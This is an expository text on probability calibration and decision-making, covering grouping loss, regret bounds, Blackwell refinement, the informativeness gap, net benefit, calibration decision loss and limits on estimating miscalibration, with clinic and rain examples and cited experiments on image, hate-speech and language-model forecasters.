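For a given variance, regret is greatest when the risks form two tight clusters, one on each side of the threshold, because variation within a side uses up variance without changing any decisions. If the cluster on the wrong side is larger, more patients receive the wrong treatment, but with the variance fixed, the cluster must also be closer to the average, so each mistake is less serious. The bound is the largest regret this trade-off allows.

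For the clinic, the upper bound is 2.5 × (√0.05 − 0.1), or about 0.31 per patient, and the actual regret is 0.25. The third population in the table comes very close to this bound, but no population can reach it exactly here because the patients in the lower cluster would need a risk slightly below zero. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that the upper bound can be reached for any average and variance when the threshold is 0.5. For the second clinic, whose threshold is 0.6, the lower bound is again zero, the upper bound is about 0.15, and the actual regret is zero.

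### Why grouping matters most near the threshold

When the outcome frequency in a level set equals the threshold, treating and not treating are equally good on average. If risk varies within the set, some patients are above the threshold and others are below it, so any policy that makes the same decision for all of them is wrong for some. In this case M is zero, and the regret is between (B + H) × G and ½ × (B + H) × √G.

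If all the clinic's patients had a calibrated forecast of 20%, but half had a true risk of 0% and half had a true risk of 40%, the variance would still be 0.04. Treating everyone would result in a loss of 800, compared with 300 for treating only the second half. The regret would be 0.5 per patient, which equals the upper bound and is twice the regret at a forecast of 30%. If the forecast were instead 50%, with half the patients at 30% and half at 70%, the variance would be the same, but treatment would be the right choice for everyone and there would be no regret.

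Suppose a miscalibrated forecast leads to the wrong action for a group of cases that share it. If the outcome's frequency in that group is close to the decision threshold, the mistake does little harm on average, because the two actions are almost equally good. The mistake does more harm when the frequency is far from the threshold. So for patients whose average risk makes treatment a close call, finding out how they differ from one another is usually more valuable than correcting the forecast they share.

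### Estimating the grouping loss

The true conditional probabilities are unknown, so one cannot calculate their variance directly. In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel and colleagues proposed a way to estimate part of it. They first group cases with similar forecasts into bins. Within each bin, a decision tree uses a series of yes-or-no questions about the cases' features to divide them into regions where the outcome seems more or less frequent. They then use a separate set of cases to calculate the outcome frequency in each region and measure how much these frequencies vary.

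In one illustration, the cases given a 70% forecast fall into two regions, where the event occurs 60% and 80% of the time. The forecast is right on average, but too high in the first region and too low in the second.

The estimator needs two corrections. First, regions with the same underlying risk will rarely have exactly the same frequency in a finite sample, so the estimator subtracts the variation expected from chance. Second, binning puts cases with somewhat different forecasts together. The predictor did distinguish those cases, so the estimator also subtracts the variation that binning adds. In simulations where the true grouping loss was known, the corrected estimate was close to but below the true value when the regions were fine enough, while the uncorrected estimate was far too high.

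The estimator misses any variation that remains inside the regions. Suppose the clinic's decision tree splits patients on a symptom that is only loosely related to the blood count that separates the two kinds of patient. One region contains 80% of the low-risk patients and 20% of the high-risk ones, and the other contains the rest. The frequencies are then 18% and 42%, and their variance is 0.0144, so the estimator detects only about a third of the true grouping loss of 0.04. A high estimate is therefore good evidence of a problem, but a low one may mean only that the tree split on the wrong features.

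An estimate of the variance that is too low also makes both bounds on regret too low, because both rise with the variance. The lower bound remains valid, apart from sampling error, but the upper bound may not. With a variance of 0.0144, the clinic's upper bound would be about 0.14 per patient, well below the actual regret of 0.25.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues used the estimator on 15 image-recognition models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Because there are too many kinds of object to check separately, they checked only the probability that each model's top answer was correct. They found little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but substantial grouping loss in most of the models on a collection of 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of the same objects. Recalibration did not remove it. After recalibration, ConvNeXt was calibrated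 overall but strongly overconfident about some kinds of image and underconfident about others. Models with similar accuracy also differed in how much grouping loss they had.

A language model that classified questions by topic gave similar results. The researchers found grouping loss on five topics missing from its training data, and no evidence of it on the five topics it had been trained on. Grouping loss may therefore be mainly a problem when a model is used on cases unlike those it was trained on. But the estimator can miss variation, so the models may also have had grouping loss on familiar cases.

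### Can estimated regret show which models are worth improving?

In *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested whether their regret estimates could be used to predict how much a model's decisions would improve with further work. The task was to detect hate speech. Platforms may want different thresholds, because missing hate speech damages a platform's reputation and removing harmless posts loses it content and users. The researchers tested all 924 combinations of 6 existing models, 14 data sets and 11 thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99. For each combination, they estimated the calibration regret from the outcome frequencies in 15 bins and the grouping regret as the midpoint between the two bounds.

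They then applied nine methods of improving the forecasts and measured how much each one increased utility. Five were forms of recalibration. The other four also used the model's internal representation of the text, so they could distinguish between posts that had the same forecast. One refitted the model's last layer. Two used stacking, which trains a new model on the representation and the original forecast. The fourth corrected the forecasts separately within groups of similar posts.

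The researchers compared predictors of these gains using r², the share of the variation in the gains that a straight-line relationship accounts for. The competing predictors were several measures of calibration error, including the ECE, along with the Brier score and the AUC. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen hateful post receives a higher forecast than a randomly chosen harmless one.

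Estimated calibration regret best predicted the gain from recalibration. Its r² was 0.88 for isotonic regression, a standard method that adjusts forecasts without reversing their order. Calibration error predicted the gain very poorly, because a miscalibrated forecast still leads to the right decision if it is on the right side of the threshold.

Estimated grouping regret had an r² of about 0.5 with the additional gain that the other four methods achieved over isotonic regression. The Brier score, the AUC and every calibration error measure had an r² of at most 0.1. For the whole gain from refitting the last layer, the r² was 0.83 for the sum of estimated grouping regret and estimated calibration regret, about 0.6 for calibration regret alone, and at most 0.2 for the conventional measures.

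The conventional measures were at a disadvantage in this comparison. Each has a single value for a given model and data set, but the gain also depends on the threshold and the size of the payoffs, which the regret estimates include. A measure that ignores the threshold could not have explained why the gain for the same model was large at one threshold and small at another. That is also a fair reason not to use one when the threshold is known. The 14 data sets were also not fully independent, since some combined others.

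The r² of 0.5 for grouping regret is lower partly because the bounds leave a range of possible values. The actual gains also tended to exceed the estimates, as expected from an estimator that detects only part of the grouping loss. Both the estimator and the refitted last layer used the representation the model had already computed, so if it did not record a difference between two posts, the estimator could not detect that difference and the refitted layer could not use it.

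Isotonic regression gave larger gains than the other four recalibration methods, including more sophisticated ones, and was at least ten times as fast. Refitting and stacking gave larger gains than any recalibration method, but stacking with one type of model took about ten million times as much computing time as isotonic regression.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues therefore recommend estimating both kinds of regret before deciding what to do. If most of the regret comes from miscalibration, recalibration is enough. If most of it comes from grouping, the model needs further training, provided the expected gain justifies the cost. If both are small and the decisions are still not good enough, they suggest collecting more informative data about each case. This last recommendation is the least reliable, because a small estimate of grouping regret may only mean that the estimator failed to find the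 groups.

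## How can one tell which of two forecasts leads to better decisions?

If two forecasters are calibrated, calibration gives no reason to choose one over the other. The first is at least as good as the second for every decision-maker if the second's forecasts could be generated from the first's without any more information about the outcome. If neither set of forecasts could be generated from the other in this way, each may be better for some users, depending on the thresholds at which they act. The statistician David Blackwell developed the theory behind this comparison in the early 1950s to rank experiments by how informative they are. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983) apply it to calibrated forecasters and call the resulting order refinement.

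### Refinement

Take the predictor that gives 500 of the clinic's patients a forecast of 10% and the other 500 a forecast of 50%. Suppose a computer fault swaps the two forecasts for a random quarter of each group. The patients now marked "10%" are 375 from the first group and 125 from the second. On average, 100 of these 500 patients are sick, as are 200 of the 500 now marked "50%". Recalibration therefore changes the forecasts to 20% and 40%. If the fault had assigned the two marks entirely at random, recalibration would have given everyone 30%, as the base-rate predictor does.

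A calibrated predictor J is at least as refined as a calibrated predictor K if some random relabelling of this kind turns J's forecasts into K's. Let j(x) be the share of cases to which J gives the forecast x, let k(z) be the share to which K gives z, and let h(z | x) be the probability that the relabelling replaces x with z. The definition requires, for every z,

Σₓ h(z | x) j(x) = k(z)

Σₓ h(z | x) x j(x) = z k(z)

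The first equation ensures that each forecast occurs as often as it does under K, and the second ensures that the new forecasts are calibrated. For the forecast of 20% in the example, the first sum is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.5. The second sum is 0.75 × 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1, which equals 0.2 × 0.5.

Merging level sets is the special case in which the relabelling is not random. The base-rate predictor is the least refined calibrated predictor, and the most refined forecasts only 0% or 100% and is always right.

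If J is a more refined predictor than K, it is at least as good for everyone, because anyone who has J's forecasts could relabel them at random and then act as K's users do. By the no-regrets guarantee, this can't beat the best response to J's forecasts. Blackwell also proved the harder converse, that if J does at least as well as K in every decision problem, some random relabelling turns J's forecasts into K's. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) notes that the same order can be described in terms of either value or added noise.

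To test for refinement, one can compare the two predictors at every decision threshold t. For each patient with a calibrated forecast p below t, a clinic saves (B + H)(t − p) on average by not treating, where B and H are the benefit and harm of treatment, as before. Its average gain over treating everyone is therefore (B + H) × S(t), where

S(t) = E[max(t − p, 0)]

J is at least as refined as K exactly when J's S(t) is at least as high as K's at every threshold t. Comparing them on yes-or-no decisions is enough, because the convex payoff curve V of any other decision problem can be built by adding up the curves of yes-or-no decisions.

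### Two predictors that cannot be ranked

Suppose the clinic can choose between two calibrated predictors for its 1,000 patients. One uses a blood test and gives the 10% and 50% forecasts. The other uses a scan and gives 800 patients a forecast of 20% and the other 200 a forecast of 70%. The table compares the two predictors for the original clinic and the second clinic, which uses the harsher drug.

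| | Blood test | Scan |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the first clinic (threshold 20%) | 450 | 700 |
| Loss of the second clinic (threshold 60%) | 600 | 500 |
| Squared error | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Log loss, in bits | 0.73 | 0.75 |

The blood test identifies 500 patients whom the first clinic should leave untreated. The scan identifies none, since its lowest forecast is 20%. But the scan identifies 200 patients whom the second clinic should treat, while the blood test never gives a forecast above 50%. Neither predictor is more refined than the other. The blood test is better for thresholds between 10% and about 37%, and the scan is better between about 37% and 70%. Below 10% and above 70%, both lead to the same decisions.

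DeGroot and Fienberg sought to rank every pair of predictors with proper losses. Under a strictly proper loss, the more refined of two calibrated predictors always scores better. When neither is more refined, the ranking depends on how much weight the loss gives to each threshold. Squared error weights all thresholds equally, and in this example the advantages of the blood test and the scan cancel exactly. Log loss gives more weight to thresholds near 0% and 100%, so the blood test scores better. Neither score shows that the second clinic should use the scan. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) argues that the lack of a universal ranking is the correct conclusion and not a weakness of the theory, because the value of medical information depends on the threshold for intervening.

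Refinement also compares using one forecaster with using another, but not with using both. DeGroot and Fienberg show that forecaster J can be at least as refined as forecaster K even though K adds useful information to J. For example, the two rain forecasters in the earlier table of 400 days are equally refined because they give each forecast equally often, but using both led to better decisions than using either alone.

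Simple ways of combining two calibrated forecasts may not produce a calibrated forecast that is more refined than both. Choosing between them at random preserves calibration, but the result is never more refined than both. Averaging them can destroy calibration. If one forecast always correctly gives 0% or 100% and the other always gives the base rate of 30%, their average is 15% whenever the event does not happen and 65% whenever it does.

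Two predictors can give the same forecasts but different amounts of information. For example, an outcome might occur 50% of the time in each of two kinds of case. A predictor that reports the kind of case as well as the 50% forecast gives more information than one that reports only the forecast, and that extra information could be valuable when combined with other evidence. *Refinement as a Service* (2026) therefore compares the signals behind the forecasts instead of the forecasts alone.

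### The informativeness gap

Refinement does not measure how much better one predictor is than another, and it applies only to calibrated predictors. In *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, Feng, Qian and Tang (2025) propose a measure without these limits, the informativeness gap. The gap of J over K is the most, in any decision problem, by which the average payoff from taking J's forecasts at face value can exceed the average payoff from doing the same with K's. They consider only problems in which each action's payoff differs by at most 1 between the two outcomes, because larger stakes would make any difference larger.

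Any two predictors J and K have two gaps, that of J over K and that of K over J. If both are calibrated, the gap of J over K is zero exactly when K is at least as refined as J. CDL is the gap of J over K when J is the recalibrated version of K.

Feng and colleagues prove that the largest advantage always occurs in a yes-or-no decision, which makes the gap easy to calculate. Their formula simplifies to

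gap of J over K = 2 × max over t of [C_J(t) − C_K(t)]

where C(t) is the average of t − y over all cases, counting zero for every case whose forecast is t or higher. For a calibrated predictor, C(t) equals S(t). For a miscalibrated one it uses the actual outcomes, so it includes the cost of decisions that the forecasts get wrong. The gap of the blood test over the scan is 0.10, at a threshold of 20%, and the gap of the scan over the blood test is 0.08, at 50%.

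The formula uses only forecasts and outcomes, not the patients' records. It also doesn't require estimating the outcome frequency in each level set, so the cases need not be sorted into bins. Halving the error of the formula's estimate takes about four times as many cases.

A rain example from Feng and colleagues shows that a miscalibrated predictor can be better than a calibrated one for everybody. It rains on half of all days, and the calibrated predictor always gives 50%. Over 20,000 days, the other predictor's record is as follows:

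| Forecast | Days | Rainy days |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9,900 | 0 |
| 49% | 100 | 51 |
| 51% | 100 | 49 |
| 100% | 9,900 | 9,900 |

The middle two forecasts, 49% and 51%, are each wrong by two percentage points. They can mislead only someone whose threshold is between those values, and that person still benefits from perfect forecasts on the other 19,800 days. With a threshold of 50%, the person makes the right choice on 19,898 days, compared with 10,000 under the constant forecast. Someone with any other threshold acts on both forecasts as they would on a forecast of 50%, so they do no worse on those 200 days than under the constant forecast.

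Errors in forecasts near 0% or 100% can be more harmful. Suppose a third predictor gives a 0% chance of rain on half of the days and 100% on the other half, but it rains on 1% of the first group and 99% of the second. Someone who loses 1 by preparing on a dry day and 199 by being caught unprepared should prepare whenever the chance of rain is at least 0.5%. With the constant forecast, they prepare every day and lose 10,000 over 20,000 days. With the third predictor, they do not prepare on the "0%" days, 100 of which are rainy, and lose 20,000 in total. Yet the gap of the constant forecast over this predictor is only 0.01, while the gap in the other direction is 0.49.

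Feng and colleagues illustrate the danger with a different predictor, which gives 1% on every dry day and 99% on every rainy day. By their formula, this predictor never does worse than the constant forecast, although they say it can. Under either predictor, users with a threshold below 1% prepare every day and those with a threshold above 99% never prepare. Users with a threshold in between always make the right choice with this predictor. The harm arises when forecasts are more extreme than the frequencies, not less.

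Tiny changes in forecasts can also have large effects on decisions. If a predictor gives a 50.1% chance of rain on every dry day and 49.9% on every rainy day, its forecasts hardly differ from 50%, but a user who prepares for rain only when the forecast is above 50% is wrong every day. Feng and colleagues prove that no measure can both track the informativeness gap and change only slightly whenever the forecasts change slightly.

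### Experiments with language-model forecasters

Feng and colleagues tested the measure on forecasts from four language models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Qwen-Plus. For weather, the models received five readings, such as humidity and air pressure, and estimated the chance of rain on one day or on two consecutive days. For Bitcoin, they could consult the previous 30 days of prices and estimated the chance that the closing price would rise by at least a given amount, using eight amounts from $100 to $3,000 and from 0.5% to 4%. Comparing each of the six pairs of models on all ten kinds of event gave 60 comparisons.

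One model was rarely at least as good as the other for every decision. But in more than 80% of the comparisons, the smaller of the two gaps was at most about 0.05, so one model was never much worse than the other. The smaller gap was at most 0.1 in essentially all the comparisons. In nearly 60% of them, the larger gap was above 0.1, a clear reason to prefer one model.

The researchers examined two comparisons in which the usual scores gave little guidance:

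| Event | Model | Squared error | ECE | Gap over the other model | Threshold where the gap occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain on one day | Gemini | 0.232 | 0.365 | 0.215 | 65% |
| | Qwen | 0.252 | 0.358 | 0.082 | 23% |
| Bitcoin up by $100 | Gemini | 0.284 | 0.168 | 0.118 | 67% |
| | GPT-4o mini | 0.283 | 0.164 | 0.042 | 37% |

Feng and colleagues prefer Gemini in both cases because it has the larger gap. This is reasonable for a provider who knows nothing about the users, but someone who acts on a 23% chance of rain would do better with Qwen. A larger gap also doesn't show that a model is worth using. Always answering 50% gives a squared error of 0.25, which is better than either model's score on Bitcoin.

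A second experiment tested six recalibration methods. The researchers fitted each method on 45% of the data and used the rest to measure the gap of the original forecasts over the adjusted ones. Exact recalibration can never lower a payoff, so this gap would be zero if the methods worked perfectly. But the methods must estimate frequencies from limited data, and some can make only certain kinds of adjustment. Temperature scaling, for example, uses a single number to move all forecasts towards 50% or away from it. In nearly half of the 40 combinations of model and event, there was a decision for which it lowered the average payoff by more than 0.05. The same was true in about 30% of combinations for histogram binning, which replaces the forecasts in each bin with the bin's outcome frequency.

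The best method fitted a smooth adjustment and then grouped the results into bins. Several methods sometimes made decisions worse even though they reduced the expected calibration error. Adding the informativeness gap to the quantity that temperature scaling minimizes made this less common.

### Unequal benefits from the same forecast

A calibrated forecast can help one person and be useless to another, even if both would do equally well without it. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson, 2025) proves that one can construct such a forecast for any two people with different thresholds.

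Suppose it rains on 500 of 1,000 days. A florist loses 0.2 by preparing on a dry day and 0.8 by failing to prepare on a wet one, so the florist should prepare when the chance of rain is above 20%. A builder's losses are reversed, which raises the threshold to 80%. If both know only the base rate of 50%, the florist prepares every day and the builder never does, and each loses a total of 100.

Now suppose a detector detects rain on half of the rainy days and never gives a false alarm. The calibrated forecast is 100% on the 250 days when the detector detects rain. Of the other 750 days, 250 are rainy, so the forecast on those days is one in three. The builder prepares only when the forecast is 100%, and loses only 50. The florist still prepares every day, because one in three is above 20%, and still loses 100.

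Both people have zero swap regret, and the forecast is more refined than the base rate. A more refined forecast is guaranteed to harm no one, but it may not benefit everyone. The general proof uses a predictor that is given the outcome in advance and designed to reveal only part of it, which Derr and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. But the detector produces the same pattern without advance access to the outcome. A provider who chooses between two calibrated predictors may therefore also be choosing who benefits.

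### Is calibration a mark of good belief?

Philosophers have asked a related question about degrees of belief, which they treat as probabilities. One view is that degrees of belief are good if they are calibrated, because they then fit the world as a true belief fits a fact. In 1983 Bas van Fraassen used this idea to defend the laws of probability, arguing that degrees of belief that break those laws could not match any possible set of frequencies.

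Van Fraassen's reflection principle, published the following year, concerns trust in one's own future opinions. If you suppose that tomorrow you will give rain a probability of 70%, you should give it 70% now. Derr and colleagues show that, for yes-or-no outcomes, calibration has the same form, with the predictor in place of the future self and the actual frequencies in place of present belief. They add that this similarity does not give recipients of a forecast a reason to trust it.

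Other results make calibration look less suitable as a test of belief. Dawid proved that coherent forecasters, whose probabilities obey the laws of probability and take past outcomes into account, must expect to be well calibrated in the long run. He considered this destructive for the theory of coherence, because actual forecasters are often miscalibrated, yet a coherent forecaster must give that possibility probability zero. Teddy Seidenfeld argued in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985) that long-run calibration therefore gives no reason to prefer one coherent person's opinions to another's, since each is certain of being well calibrated.

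The simplest objection to judging forecasts by calibration is that anyone who knows the base rate can be calibrated by reporting it every time and ignoring all other evidence. Forecasts can also become less calibrated as they get closer to the truth. If it rains on half of all days, someone who switches from forecasting 50% every day to forecasting 1% on every dry day and 99% on every rainy day is closer to the truth every day but no longer calibrated. James Joyce's *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998) defends the laws of probability by appealing to accuracy, or closeness to the truth, instead of calibration.

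Over a short period, forecasters can improve their expected calibration score by hiding what they know, as Seidenfeld also pointed out. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 10% on Saturday and 90% on Sunday. If they report these figures, each probability is used only once, and the expected ECE over the two days is 0.18. If they report 50% for both days, there is an 82% chance that exactly one day will be rainy, which would make the ECE zero, so the expected ECE is only 0.09. Squared error gives the opposite incentive, since its expected value is 0.09 for the honest report and 0.25 for reporting 50% on both days.

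One reply to the base-rate objection is that 30% is the right degree of belief for someone who knows only that 30% of patients are sick. A doctor who has also seen the blood test and still says 30% is at fault for ignoring evidence, but calibration does not test for that. On this view, calibration is one requirement among several, and it cannot show which of two people used the evidence better.

Another reply is to assess calibration and refinement together. Bröcker shows that proper losses reward both, and argues that this justifies using them to measure forecast quality, since both are desirable independently of scores. A calibration measure can also be designed to remove the incentive to be evasive. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) constructs calibration errors whose expected value, among calibrated predictors, is never higher for the more informative one.

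## How much does imperfect calibration cost, and can the cost be measured?

Miscalibration harms a decision-maker only when the forecast and the actual frequency of the outcome lie on opposite sides of the decision threshold. Take a level set with forecast v and outcome frequency r, and let t be the threshold. In a yes-or-no decision, the calibration regret per case is

(B + H) × |r − t| if v and r are on opposite sides of t, and 0 otherwise

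Here B and H are the benefit and harm of treatment, as before. The formula leaves out grouping regret.

Suppose the clinic uses the same forecast for all 1,000 patients, 30% of whom are sick. A forecast of 25% causes no loss, because it leads to the same treatment as 30%. For a forecast of 15%, the formula gives a loss of 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 per patient, or 500 in total, as calculated earlier. A forecast of 1% would cause the same loss.

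Whenever there is a cost, t lies between v and r, so |r − t| is at most |r − v|. Averaging over the level sets gives

calibration regret ≤ (B + H) × ECE

For the clinic's 15% forecast, the ECE is 0.15, so the bound is 0.75 per patient, while the actual regret is 0.5. The bound can be far too high, as with the 25% forecast, where the bound is 0.25 but the regret is zero.

### Net benefit

Medical researchers often report the value of a risk model as its net benefit, a measure that Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006:

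net benefit = share of patients treated and sick − t/(1 − t) × share treated and healthy

The factor t/(1 − t) equals H/B, so it converts unnecessary treatments into the same units as necessary ones. For the clinic it is 1/4. Treating everyone has a net benefit of 0.3 − 0.7/4 = 0.125, and treating no one has a net benefit of zero. The 15% forecast leads the clinic to treat no one, which lowers the net benefit by 0.125. Multiplying by B = 4 gives the regret of 0.5 per patient.

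A model is clinically harmful if, at some threshold, its net benefit is lower than that of treating everyone or treating no one, whichever is better. In 2015, Van Calster and Vickers showed in simulations that miscalibration can make a model harmful in this sense (reported in Rothblum and Yona, 2022, *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*). *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* distinguishes two ways this tends to happen. Underestimating risk can make a model worse than treating everyone when the threshold is below the base rate, as with the clinic's 15% forecast. Overestimating risk can make it worse than treating no one when the threshold is above the base rate.

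Suppose the second clinic, whose threshold is 60%, uses a predictor that overestimates some patients' risk. It forecasts 70% for the 500 patients whose actual risk is 50%, and 10% for the others. The clinic treats 250 sick patients and 250 healthy ones. Its net benefit is 0.25 − 1.5 × 0.25 = −0.125, so it would do better to treat no one.

Rothblum and Yona also cite a real example, the Framingham score, which estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. When Collins and Altman tested it on a large group of general-practice patients in the UK in 2012, it overestimated the risk for both women and men, and using it was harmful at thresholds of around 20% and higher.

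Even a small calibration error can do a lot of harm when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose a predictor gives everyone a 100% chance of being sick, and 95% of them are. If treating a healthy patient does 99 times as much harm as treating a sick one does good, treatment is worthwhile only when the chance of sickness is above 99%. The predictions therefore lead a doctor to treat everyone, for an average net benefit of 0.95 − 99 × 0.05 = −4 per patient, where 1 is the benefit of treating a sick patient. Treating no one would have a net benefit of zero.

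*A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* notes that net benefit is especially sensitive to miscalibration of risks close to the treatment threshold, where a small error can change the decision. In its data, poor calibration within some groups of patients lowered the models' net benefit but had little effect on the differences between models that were miscalibrated in similar ways. A comparison of two models may therefore be reliable even if each model's estimated benefit is not.

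### The largest loss in any decision

Hu and Wu introduced the calibration decision loss, or CDL, for designers who don't know their users' thresholds but want to know how much any user could lose. CDL is the largest average loss from trusting a forecast instead of its recalibrated version, across all decision problems with payoffs between 0 and 1. The maximum loss scales with the range of payoffs. If a user's best and worst results differ by $100, the user loses at most $100 × CDL per decision on average.

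CDL satisfies

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE

The lower bound comes from the squared-error problem, where the loss is the mean squared gap between forecast and frequency. That loss is at least the square of the mean gap.

The proof of the upper bound starts with one level set, the cases that share a forecast v and in which the event occurs with frequency r. If the probability were v, the decision-maker's chosen action would be at least as good as any other. Each action's expected payoff is linear in the probability, with a slope between −1 and 1 because payoffs are between 0 and 1. Moving the probability from v to r can therefore improve another action relative to the chosen one by at most 2 × |r − v|. The average of |r − v| over all cases is the ECE, so the average loss is at most twice the ECE.

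Gopalan and Hu give two examples that show how much CDL can vary for the same ECE. In the first, a predictor always gives a 50% chance of rain, but it rains on 55% of days, so the ECE is 0.05. Suppose someone receives 1 for each correct guess about whether it will rain, and guesses "dry" when the forecast is 50%. They are right on 45% of days. With the recalibrated forecast of 55%, they would guess "rain" and be right on 55% of days, so they lose an average of 0.10 per day, twice the ECE.

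Suppose another predictor's forecasts are spread evenly between 5% and 100%, and each is 5 percentage points too high. The ECE is again 0.05. But for someone with a threshold of 50%, only forecasts between 50% and 55% lead to the wrong action, which is about one case in 19. The mistakes are also small, because the actual frequency in those cases is between 45% and 50%. The same reasoning applies at every threshold, so the CDL is at most 0.0026, just above the square of the ECE.

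The two predictors have the same ECE, but the largest possible loss from miscalibration is nearly 40 times as high for one as for the other. A high ECE therefore does not show that the loss is large, although a low ECE does guarantee that it is small.

### Why this loss cannot be estimated from data

In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) set out two requirements for a measure of miscalibration. It should be actionable, meaning that a low value guarantees good decisions, and testable, meaning that we can estimate it reliably from a limited number of cases. Expected calibration error (ECE) and calibration decision loss (CDL) are actionable but not testable.

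If forecasts never repeat, data cannot establish that a predictor is calibrated. Suppose a predictor's forecasts are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, to many decimal places. If it is calibrated, it rains with probability 0.4127 whenever the forecast is 0.4127. Now suppose a second predictor makes forecasts the same way, but for each possible forecast, a weighted coin toss has settled in advance whether rain always or never follows it. The forecast 0.4127 had a 41.27% chance of being assigned to rain. The second predictor is badly miscalibrated, because rain follows each forecast either 0% or 100% of the time, and anyone who knew the assignments could make perfect decisions. But until a forecast repeats, the two predictors produce statistically identical data, so no calculation on the data can tell them apart.

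Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, use the calibrated version of this predictor to show what goes wrong when one calculates CDL directly from a sample. Each level set contains one case, so recalibration replaces every forecast with the outcome itself and seems to remove all error. The CDL of the sample is always at least 1/9, however many cases there are, although the predictor's actual CDL is zero. Bairaktari and colleagues conclude that no measure can have both of these properties:

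- It is at least as high as the swap regret of the exact best response, for every set of forecasts and outcomes and every decision problem with payoffs between 0 and 1.
- Its value on samples from a calibrated predictor approaches zero as the samples grow.

Rossellini and colleagues prove a related limit on recalibration. The forecasts of any method that can guarantee a low ECE from n cases, whatever the data, must usually take at most about n² different values. With many more values, n cases would rarely include any repeats. The limit rules out such a guarantee for methods that produce a continuous range of forecasts, such as Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to adjust forecasts.

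Grouping similar forecasts into bins lets us treat them as repeats of the same forecast, but the estimated expected calibration error (ECE) can depend on the number of bins. Suppose a predictor gives a 49.9% chance of rain on every dry day and 50.1% on every rainy day, and half of all days are rainy. With two equal-width bins, the two forecasts fall in separate bins and the estimated ECE is about 0.5. With three, both fall in the middle bin and the estimate is zero.

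The informativeness gap can be measured without bins when both predictors' forecasts are available. For CDL, however, one of the two is the recalibrated predictor, and constructing it requires the frequencies, which are unknown.

### Restricting the alternative rules

One solution is to compare the best response with fewer alternatives. Many measures of miscalibration have the form

max over w of E[w(p(x)) × (y − p(x))]

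where w gives each forecast a weight between −1 and 1. If w can be any such function, the maximum is the ECE, which results from a weight of 1 wherever the forecast is too low and −1 wherever it is too high. The ECE is hard to estimate because these weights can differ completely between forecasts that are almost equal.

Rossellini and colleagues allow only weights that are constant within one interval of forecasts and zero outside it. The result is the cutoff calibration error:

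max over intervals I of | E[(y − p(x)) × 1{p(x) in I}] |

The term 1{p(x) in I} is 1 if the forecast is in the interval and 0 otherwise. In a yes-or-no decision, the loss compared with any monotone rule is at most 2(B + H) times this error. A monotone rule that acts at one forecast also acts at every higher one. The clinic could use such a rule to treat patients with forecasts above 10% or 30% instead of 20%, but not to treat only those between 20% and 50%. Rossellini and colleagues consider this restriction sensible, since nobody would carry an umbrella only when the chance of rain was between 20% and 50%.

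With 95% probability, an estimate from n cases is within about 22.4/√n of the true cutoff error. Guaranteeing an accuracy of 0.05 at that probability would take about 200,000 cases. The formula has to hold for the worst possible data, so typical estimates should be closer.

The restriction can hide a large loss. Suppose the clinic's patients are divided equally among 100 forecasts, from 20.1% to 30.0% in steps of 0.1 percentage points. The actual frequency alternates between 20 points below the forecast and 20 points above it. In any interval, the errors cancel except for at most one forecast, so the cutoff error is only 0.002. The clinic treats everyone, and loses 0.375 per patient compared with a rule that treats only the patients whose forecasts are too low. No monotone rule can recover more than 0.02 per patient of this loss.

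Bairaktari and colleagues object that monotone rules reveal only a general tendency to forecast too high or too low, and miss problems such as overconfidence. They are right that these rules miss some problems, including cases like the clinic's, where the outcome becomes less frequent as the forecast rises. But overconfidence is a poor example. If forecasts of 10% and 90% should have been 30% and 70%, correcting them preserves their order, so monotone rules can detect the error.

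Rossellini and colleagues also showed that isotonic regression brings the cutoff error close to zero with enough data, whatever the original predictor. Platt scaling may leave a predictor miscalibrated even with unlimited data, because it fits an S-shaped curve that may not match the actual frequencies.

Gopalan and colleagues identified the other sets of alternative rules for which the loss can be estimated. The number of cases needed depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of forecasts for which the rules can produce every possible pattern of acting and not acting. It is one for rules that act above a cutoff, because no such rule acts at the lower of two forecasts but not at the higher. It is also finite for rules that act within a limited number of intervals, such as between 20% and 40% or above 70%.

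Allowing only gradual adjustments to the forecasts does not help. Even if the adjusted forecast can never change faster than the original one, tiny adjustments can put any selection of the forecasts near a threshold on one side of it and the rest on the other. The VC dimension is therefore infinite, and no number of cases is enough.

### Adding noise or rounding before acting

Another solution is to keep the full set of alternatives and change how people use the forecasts. The smooth calibration error has the same form as the measures above, but its weights cannot change faster than the forecast does. It roughly equals the average amount the forecasts would have to change to become calibrated. It is easy to estimate and changes little when the forecasts change little, but someone who acts on a sharp threshold can still decide badly when it is low. For example, it is tiny for the earlier predictor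 that gives 50.1% on dry days and 49.9% on rainy ones, yet someone who prepares for rain only when the forecast is above 50% would prepare on every dry day and no rainy day.

*Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) shows that decision-makers can protect themselves by adding random noise to the forecast before choosing the best response. If the noise is equally likely to be anything from −5 to +5 percentage points, the person prepares on 51% of dry days and 49% of rainy days. They are then right 49% of the time instead of never, which is nearly as good as acting on a calibrated forecast of 50%.

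Adding noise to forecasts makes decisions less sensitive to tiny errors, but too much noise makes the forecasts less useful. The best balance is noise of about the square root of the smooth calibration error, which keeps the loss to the same order of magnitude as the noise. For an error of 0.01, that means noise of up to about 10 percentage points and a possible loss of around 0.1. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* proves that no bound on the loss based on this error can improve on the square root.

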